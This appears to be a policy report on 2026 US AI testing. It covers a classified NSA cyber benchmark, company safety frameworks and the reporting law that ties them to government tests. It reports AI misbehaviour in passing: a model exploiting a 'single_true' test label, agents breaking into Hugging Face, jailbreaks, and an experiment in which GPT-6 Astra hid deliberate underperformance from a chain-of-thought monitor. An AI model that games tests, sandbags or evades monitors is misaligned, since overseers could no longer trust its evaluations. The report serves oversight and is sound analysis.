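The force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The period ends in mid-February 2027. The president's science advisers will write a report for the force on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

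None of these announcements changes the classified benchmark, the threshold or the NSA director's role. Stan reports that the first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. The charter calls for ways to improve the government's response to incidents under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force could still affect the tests indirectly. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Michael is a senior official in the department that contains it, so their recommendations could easily reach the testing programme.

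The August framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. The force has also begun to fill this gap with a new system that sends reports to the government, which won't necessarily publish them. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department during testing to explain why the force was considering compulsory reporting.

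On 3 December members of the force met six companies that had signed the September accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These checks on how companies control their models could complement the NSA's tests of what the models can do, but finding good internal controls doesn't show that a model falls below the threshold.

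### What needs to be secret

Hiding the tasks helps keep the results accurate. Public tasks could end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and make a model look more dangerous than it was. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could also train its model to refuse or fail those tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact.

The tasks may also contain methods of attack that still work. Hickok, who criticizes the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

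These reasons apply less to the threshold. A criminal would gain little from learning that a model is covered if it can take over a well-defended company network in most attempts. A company might try to keep its model just below a published threshold, but the order already allows officials to discuss their assessments with developers. Secrecy therefore hides the threshold more from Congress, smaller companies and independent researchers than from the firms with a reason to stay below it.

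A score of, say, 70 per cent would be of little use to outsiders unless they also knew which abilities were tested, the token budget, the number of runs and the known faults. AISI published such details about Zero Energy, including the misconfigured router. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar fault, only people with clearance can find it.

The number of runs matters just as much. If the NSA's threshold were success in more than half of attempts, 6 successes in 10 wouldn't be enough to establish whether a model's underlying success rate was above it. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the NSA would designate a model on so little evidence.

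Hickok would accept less than full publication. She objects that the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and leaves the public unable to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. A summary or an audit by cleared staff could expose inconsistent decisions without revealing any of the tasks.

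The secrecy of the framework is harder to defend, because a document about confidentiality, access and whom to contact needn't contain any test questions. Both supporters and opponents of regulation have criticized this secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said in a post quoted by Nolan that a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public won't learn the criteria or which companies are involved. Companies that officials didn't brief may also not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

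The order may also have reduced what the public learns from other tests. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's work also covers chemistry, biology and the general abilities of Chinese models, so the reasons for classifying a cyber benchmark don't justify withholding all of its reports.

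### The NSA's two roles

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is more concerned with who makes the decisions than with secrecy. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the authority and expertise to catch an error, such as a threshold so high that it misses a dangerous model.

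This reading relies on the ambiguous phrase "such a determination". The order also has two other departments help build the benchmark and requires the director to consult several officials. But the director doesn't have to follow their advice, and if the benchmark is faulty, the people best placed to notice helped build it. The objection holds even if the NSA shares the first of its two roles.

The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These non-profit organisations do long-term technical work for the government. The Department of War would choose qualified centres as outside assessors, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal use, works similarly. The federation also wants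 NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

It concedes that another assessor would add time and resources, but argues that this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Finding the time may be harder, because if the assessor had to check every result within the 30-day window, the NSA would have to finish its own tests sooner. Checking the benchmark once, before officials use it on any model, would take less time and would still catch faults like the one involving Zero Energy's router.

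Developers don't fund the centres, which makes the centres more independent than an auditor that a company hires. But they depend on the government, and the department that would choose them contains the NSA. They would be well placed to find technical mistakes, but might be less willing to say that the NSA had treated a company unfairly.

### Whether developers can really refuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The argument is that a company can't freely refuse a review by a government that also controls its exports and buys its products. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

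Two cases from June 2026 support this argument. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models, and disabled both for its customers. The government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 the abilities of the more dangerous Mythos. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and other public models had similar weaknesses.

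The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on the release of future models, according to a letter from Lutnick described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Refusing a later review could therefore mean breaking a commitment Anthropic made to get its products back on the market.

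On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government had asked it to, though it was not under an order. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (The Straits Times) reported that OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later releases. Altman supported extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

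These cases show that the government can delay a release without a licensing law. They are weaker evidence about the August framework, which didn't exist yet. The government used export law against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI. A settled procedure with a 30-day limit could be less arbitrary than either. Neither company had refused a review under the framework, so the cases don't show what would happen to a company that did.

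Anthropic's other dispute with the government gives companies a further reason to be careful. Earlier in the year, the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and the company sued. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that officials could use the order's role in choosing trusted partners to punish companies that had fallen out with the administration.

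Customers could add to the pressure. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers, whose own models apparently can't enter the process, expect buyers to prefer models that look government-approved. A bill in Congress would make NSA review compulsory.

Better evidence would come from seeing what happened to a developer that released a covered model without offering it for review. If the company faced no consequences, the scheme would look voluntary after all. But the public might never hear of such a case, because the order doesn't require the government to say which models are covered.

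## How test results enter voluntary risk management frameworks

Under Executive Order 14409, the government decides how much cyber ability makes a model "covered". With most other tests, the developer decides what a result means and what to do about it. Developers make these decisions using voluntary risk management frameworks. These range from NIST's general advice for any organisation that works with AI to the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic write for their own models.

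### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. The last column of the table applies them to Heron, the model made by the fictitious developer Larkfield.

| Function | What the organisation does | What Larkfield might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and gives people responsibility for risks | Name the executive who can stop a release |
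| Map | Works out how people will use the system and what could go wrong | List Heron's likely customers and attackers |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the risks it has found | Run the 40 practice break-ins |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat and whether to go ahead | Build a filter against requests for attack code |

In the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, testing falls under the Measure function. The framework asks organisations to choose suitable measurements, document their tests, involve people who didn't build the system, and record which risks they can't measure. Under the Manage function, they use the results to decide whether development or release should continue. The Govern function applies throughout, so staff should know who can stop a release before they receive a bad result.

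The framework sets no pass mark. It advises organisations to stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, but lets them decide how much risk to accept. Larkfield could have set its threshold at 35 successful break-ins instead of 25, released Heron without delay, and still followed the framework. This flexibility suits general advice, because an error rate that is harmless in a shopping assistant could kill someone in a hospital. It is less helpful when a model could be used to attack people who never chose to use it.

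NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or sector. The generative AI profile, AI 600-1, lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests about 200 actions, such as red-teaming. The profile has no pass marks either. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), NIST announced the final version in July 2024, together with a first draft of AI 800-1.

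AI 800-1 is closer to the work of the testing institutes. Its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, came out in January 2025, days before Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. The draft sets out voluntary practices for finding, measuring and reducing risks to public safety and national security. NIST added an appendix on evaluation methods after more than 70 experts commented on the first version. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version, and NIST does not appear to have published one since.

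NIST is also revising the main framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST's website still listed the revision as in progress. These deletions have little to do with tests for dangerous capabilities, but they show that a new government can change a framework written by a government agency. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST also announced a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure.

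### From a threat to a decision

The *frontier safety frameworks* that developers write for their own models are more specific than NIST's. Some American states now require them, and the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories for similar documents. The frameworks differ in wording but mostly follow the same steps. The examples below come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model.

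1. The developer describes a threat scenario, including who might cause harm and what currently stops them. One of OpenAI's scenarios is an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used computer system. For biological weapons, the company thinks that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory skill.
2. It sets a capability threshold at the point where the scenario becomes realistic. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats.
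3. It tests the model. Nobody can safely check whether a novice with the model's help could make a weapon, so most tests measure part of the job, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI requires them for a High model before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.
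5. The developer estimates the remaining risk by attacking its own safeguards and considering what a determined person could still do.
6. It decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

Getting from a test score to a capability threshold takes a lot of judgement. OpenAI gives most of its biology tests an "indicative threshold", which for the High level is usually a score that only the top fifth of experts would beat. Astra's results were as follows:

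| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit knowledge test, Astra crosses the threshold only if its refusals count as successes. OpenAI counts them because a model with good refusal training would otherwise look less knowledgeable than it is. The resulting score is an upper limit, since Astra might have answered some of those questions wrongly. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company is considering retiring two of those three tests because they may have become too easy, and says that laboratory trials with novices could eventually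 change its conclusion.

The Critical level in biology is harder to test. A model reaches it if it can help experts develop dangerous new threats, or can complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all of them. In one, Astra predicted how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and the threshold was 0.600.

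OpenAI had 14 outside experts help with the thresholds for the three newest tests, and acknowledges that setting them was difficult. It also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had used a label in the test software containing "single_true" to infer how many correct answers to look for. A framework that had permanently tied its threshold to that test would have had the same flaw.

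### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, making it the first model OpenAI had designated as Critical. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

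Benchmarks gave OpenAI a strong but imperfect reason to suspect this. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one task, however, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed too recently to be in the model's training data. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two unreported flaws.

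The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they told Astra to attack the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and took full control within 12 hours.

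Irregular, the private company that also supplied test environments to Anthropic, found a large improvement too. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI could have cited Irregular's findings and the narrow range of its own laboratory attacks, which covered only two kinds of target, to argue that Astra had not shown it could break into "many" hardened systems. It chose the more cautious reading, although this meant extra safeguards and a slower release. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes apply its own framework strictly, but OpenAI made the decision shortly after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when a lenient reading would have been hard to defend in public.

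The safeguards included encrypting saved versions of the model, monitoring its actions and reasoning, and reserving the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitoring might also interrupt legitimate work. Four private red teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attack code, and the company then tried to block them. Based on an internal report, OpenAI's leaders concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release. The public has seen only a summary of that report.

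### The government's part in the Astra decision

Government tests played little visible part in the designation. The cyber section of the system card relies on work by OpenAI and Irregular. AISI's results on Zero Energy came three months later, too late to influence the decision.

AISI did contribute to the evidence about safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring partly depends on reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. When AISI gave instructions about how to write this reasoning, Astra followed them in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Both abilities could help a model hide what it was doing. But AISI had limited time, did not test whether Astra escaped monitoring, and made no overall judgement.

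In an experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal this. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, and there is no evidence that it held back on the threshold tests. If a later model did, a finding that it had not reached a threshold would be the most likely to be wrong.

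A government test mattered more to the release of GPT-5.6, whose most capable version OpenAI had rated High in cyber. Axios reported in July that OpenAI had limited the launch at the government's request, and that the launch widened after further testing by CAISI and meetings with officials, for which OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington. The testing therefore affected the release separately from OpenAI's own framework.

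### Claude Opus 5.5 and the CB thresholds

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, which resemble OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making known weapons |
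| Upper threshold | Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people | CB-2: replacing world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish |

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company therefore had to protect the model against misuse by people with modest skills, but did not have to treat it as a substitute for the best specialists.

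It is harder to show that a model is below a threshold than above one, because a model may fail a test only because the test was poor or the elicitation weak. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* made this kind of criticism of Anthropic's assessment of a related model, Mythos 5.1. It noted that the newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of, an RNA design task, dated from May 2026. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organisations, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. The criticism also applies to Opus 5.5 if Anthropic relied on the same tests for it.

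Anthropic also saves work by comparing a new model with its strongest existing one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on the judgement that the new model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The card for Opus 4.8 took a similar approach. This is reasonable when a company releases a model every few weeks, but a mistake about the strongest model can carry over to every model compared with it.

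Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists red-teaming with government testers at CAISI among the evaluations made under the RSP. It is unclear whether any government test contributed to the finding on Opus 5.5. Anthropic made the final judgement itself and did not need any government body to agree.

### One score, two decisions

A company's response to a test result depends heavily on where it sets its threshold. In an invented example, Larkfield and a rival, Pellworth, give their new models the same 50 questions about failed laboratory procedures. Each model answers 31 correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses to answer 9, so both companies report a score of 62 per cent.

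Larkfield's threshold is 55 per cent, the score of a typical expert. Its model scores higher, so the company adds a filter for dangerous biology questions and delays the release by a month. Pellworth's threshold is 70 per cent, the score of a very good expert. It releases its model immediately with ordinary refusal training.

Both companies have followed their frameworks and reported their results honestly. Pellworth could argue that advice that is wrong so often wouldn't help a novice much. Larkfield could reply that a novice may need only average advice that is available at any hour.

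Pellworth could reach a different decision without changing its threshold. If it counted refusals as successes, as OpenAI does, its model would score 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. It could also take account of uncertainty. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 31 successes out of 50 is about 48 to 74 per cent, which includes both companies' thresholds. If the two frameworks required safeguards unless the whole interval was below the threshold, both companies would have to apply them.

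Besides the threshold and the score, readers therefore need to know how the company treats refusals and what it does when a result is too uncertain to show whether the model crossed the threshold.

### International commitments and tools

Governments have tried to make company frameworks more alike without making them compulsory. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, state what level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and explain how they would keep their models below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level.

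Under the Seoul text, companies should also consider outside evaluations where appropriate, including those by their home governments. A government test can therefore inform a company's decision, but the company chooses how much weight to give it. The commitments carry no penalties and set no common thresholds, so a company could set a very high threshold and keep its promise without doing much.

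Through the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a voluntary reporting framework based on the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about matters such as how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers.

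Because every company answers the same questions, readers can see, for example, which companies use outside testers. But the answers describe general practices, so they are a poor guide to whether a particular model crossed a threshold. The OECD doesn't repeat the companies' tests, and a well-written answer may owe as much to a company's communications staff as to the quality of its testing.

Singapore's government introduced AI Verify in 2022. It combines a checklist of an organisation's practices with software tests for qualities such as fairness and robustness. The original software was designed for conventional machine-learning systems, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. Moonshot, a tool released in 2024, lets a company both benchmark and red-team language models.

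In October 2023 Singapore and NIST published a mapping that shows where AI Verify and the NIST framework cover the same kind of work. For example, a company that has documented its robustness tests for AI Verify can reuse those records under the NIST framework's Measure function. A result under one framework doesn't automatically count as a pass under the other. Under both, the organisation decides what result is good enough, and using AI Verify doesn't guarantee that a system is safe.

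Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, and as leaving open the possibility of later regulation. Trump has encouraged industry "self-policing".

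An outside auditor could check whether OpenAI ran every test that its framework requires, or whether a filter works as well as the company claims. But without common thresholds, the auditor would have to judge the company mainly against its own rules. The minimum internal standards that the signatories have promised could help if they cover dangerous capabilities and not only matters such as access and record-keeping.

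Auditing may also become harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee. For example, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models, so auditors would have less reason to trust that reasoning.

### Who should set the thresholds

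Tests go out of date quickly, which is a reason not to fix test methods in law and also the best argument for letting developers set their own thresholds. When OpenAI assessed Astra, it dropped two of the cyber tests it had used to assess the High level, because they had become too easy for recent models, and replaced two of its three biology tests for the Critical level. A common threshold that required a certain score on any of these tests would already be out of date.

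The same test score could reasonably call for different safeguards depending on how a model is released. SIIA, an American trade association for software and information companies, objected in its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1 that the draft treated advanced models as too uniform. The objection has some force, because a company can watch how customers use a closed model and block an account, but it loses that control once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. SIIA also wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where there was no technical guidance on how to carry them out.

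However, the company that sets a threshold also bears the consequences of crossing it. A stricter threshold may delay a release, upset customers and reduce revenue. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that companies sometimes choose the stricter answer anyway, but outsiders can't ensure that the next company, or the same company under more pressure, will do the same.

Companies can also change their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its RSP and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This seems hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop or release a model with intolerable risks, which made no exception for competition. The Seoul commitments had no enforcement mechanism.

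The rewrite also changed how Anthropic uses test results. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, says that the new policy focuses less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on regular reports about the overall risk from all of Anthropic's models. There was a practical reason for this change, since a longer explanation of the evidence may be more honest when tests no longer give a clear yes or no. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, says that the tests meant to rule out dangerous autonomy had become too easy, and that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

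Overall assessments can also use evidence other than test scores. In September 2026, Anthropic said that one of its assessments reflected increased uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations. But outsiders can more easily tell when a company breaks a promise to act at a fixed threshold than when it breaks a promise to weigh all the evidence.

The wording of a threshold can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 previously covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, but in a version of the RSP that applied by May 2026, it covered replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more specific, which should make testing easier, but it also sounds like a higher bar. A model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing its best scientist might have met the old threshold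 but not the new one.

Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause also supports common thresholds. A company that stops alone may lose ground to a less careful competitor, which leaves the public with little protection. OpenAI has a similar provision that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided it meets conditions such as announcing the change. If all the leading companies had to act at the same threshold, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would need an exception for competition from the others.

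A common threshold could still be a bad one. If every company had to agree to it, the least cautious could hold out for a high one. If a government set it, it might be secret, as the NSA's is, or change after an election. A mistake would affect every developer at once, whereas with separate frameworks, one company might notice a danger the others missed.

Many of these problems become smaller if the common threshold describes an ability and allows the tests to change. OpenAI's High level in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 already describe nearly the same ability, so a shared minimum there would require little change from either company. Developers could still set stricter thresholds and choose how to test for them, provided they explained how each result led to the decision. Whenever they change a threshold, they should also have to publish the old wording next to the new and say which of their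 existing models would have crossed each version.

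## How a law can tie company reports to government tests

A law that requires developers to report test results must also specify which tests count. Reports will be hard to compare if every developer chooses its own tests, but a single test named in the law may be outdated within a year as models improve. The United States tried to avoid both problems in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report results of tests based on government guidance, which NIST had not yet written and never finished.

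### Six ways to make the connection

| What the law requires | Who picks the test | If no standard exists yet |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests that follow government guidance | The agency that writes the guidance | The duty waits, or an interim rule applies |
| A pass mark | The legislature or a regulator | Nobody can pass or fail, so the regulator must block releases or let them through unchecked |
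| Compliance with a general duty, with a presumption of conformity for those who follow a recognised standard | A standards body, subject to official recognition | The duty can still apply, but companies must prove compliance some other way |
| An explanation of how the developer uses standards | The developer | The developer describes its own method |
| A check by a licensed assessor | The assessor | The assessor relies on its own judgement |
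| A test run by the government | The testing agency | There is no result until the agency builds a test |

Government guidance makes results easier to compare but doesn't set a passing score. Under such a law, Larkfield would have to use the tools and number of attempts in the guidance, so it couldn't report 12 successful break-ins for Heron when a proper test would show 31, but it could still release Heron whatever the score.

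A law can block the release of models that miss a pass mark, and China uses pass rates to screen generative AI services before they open to the public. Such a law also has to limit how often a developer can take the test. Suppose it forbids the release of any model that succeeds at more than 20 of 40 attempted break-ins. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent will stay within the limit by luck in about 13 per cent of tests. If its developer can run the test five times and submit the lowest score, the chance of approval rises to about 50 per cent (1 − 0.87⁵).

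The EU's AI Act uses a *presumption of conformity*, which means that a company that follows a recognised standard is taken to comply with the law until someone shows otherwise. It can use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough. When the standard is late, companies must still comply, but without this easier way to prove it. This is probably hardest on small developers, who can't spend as much on lawyers and technical evidence.

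Some American states instead require developers to explain how they use standards. Such a law can take effect immediately and doesn't need rewriting when a better test appears. But a company can say its tests were "informed by" NIST guidance without saying which parts it ignored. Regulators need the power to ask further questions, or companies may explain very little.

Several American proposals would use *independent verification organisations*, private assessors that the government licenses to check a developer's risk management. These assessors could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new regulation. However, developers might choose the most lenient assessor. The government would also need some idea of what makes a good test to decide which assessors to license, so licensing doesn't completely remove the need for a standard.

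Government testing means the developer no longer controls elicitation, but it requires staff, computing power and access to the model. It can also start late. According to CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment*, the benchmark for Executive Order 14409 had not been developed when Trump signed the order. The delay mattered less because participation was voluntary. Had testing been compulsory, officials would have had to delay releases or allow them without a test.

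### The clauses of Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST, acting for the Commerce Secretary, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to establish guidelines that would enable developers "to conduct AI red-teaming tests". The reporting requirement was therefore due almost six months before the testing guidelines.

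Companies had to report on their training activities, who held their *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected both. Under section 4.2(a)(i)(C), they also had to report performance in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST", together with their safety measures. Until NIST had developed the guidance, they had to include the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four subjects:

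- making it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

The interim rule covered only tests a company had already chosen to run. If Larkfield had tested Heron's knowledge of biological weapons, it had to report the result, but a competitor that had not run such a test had nothing to report. The list also omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the ability to evade human control through deception, all of which were in the order's description of a dangerous model.

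The order applied to *dual-use foundation models*, broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

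A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Developers also have to count operations in the same way. Commerce later specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A company that counted this as one would report half as much compute for the same training run.

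Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second and its machines had fast enough connections. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 12 days. A real run might reach 40 per cent of that speed and take 29 days.

### Why a defence law applied

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president take steps to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The Act lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of industry's capabilities. The president had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out such studies.

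The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasoning in its proposed reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS said military suppliers were already putting AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, and would need more capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know which companies could make such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure. It also had to prepare for the possibility that foreign adversaries or others would use the models to develop weapons.

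This argument works well for reliability tests, since an unpredictable model could cause a fatal accident in military equipment. It applies less directly to tests of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. BIS said the results of such tests would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter the danger, or stronger protection against theft and misuse. Its usual industry surveys mostly cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research.

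The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It called the rule an abuse of emergency powers and argued that AI was not an emergency that justified such measures. This objection seems better suited to some other uses of the Act, because the information power BIS quoted doesn't mention an emergency. The group's complaint that the reports would continue indefinitely was stronger, because a permanent reporting system goes much further than an occasional survey.

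The choice of law also limited what BIS could do about a bad test result. The proposed rule gave it no power to stop a release. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing in Pratt's Government Contracting Law Report (2024), expected the information to shape later policy, possibly including more licensing controls. Refusing to report carried a possible fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would have meant little to a company that could afford a training run of this size, but the prison term might have been a stronger deterrent for its executives.

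### Reports without guidance

BIS sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It has kept the answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many companies had tested for each danger or whether anyone in government acted on the results.

NIST published its draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, on 26 July, the last day of its 270-day deadline, according to Akin Gump's account of that day's releases. The order didn't say whether a draft was enough to end the interim rule. A company could have argued either that NIST had developed guidance and the company's tests should follow it, or that the company should wait for the final version.

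NIST also had to explain what a red-team test was. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warned in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that practitioners used the term for many different techniques. So two companies could both report "red-teaming" when one had asked a contractor to try some rude prompts and the other had spent a month simulating a hostile government.

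### The proposed rule of September 2024

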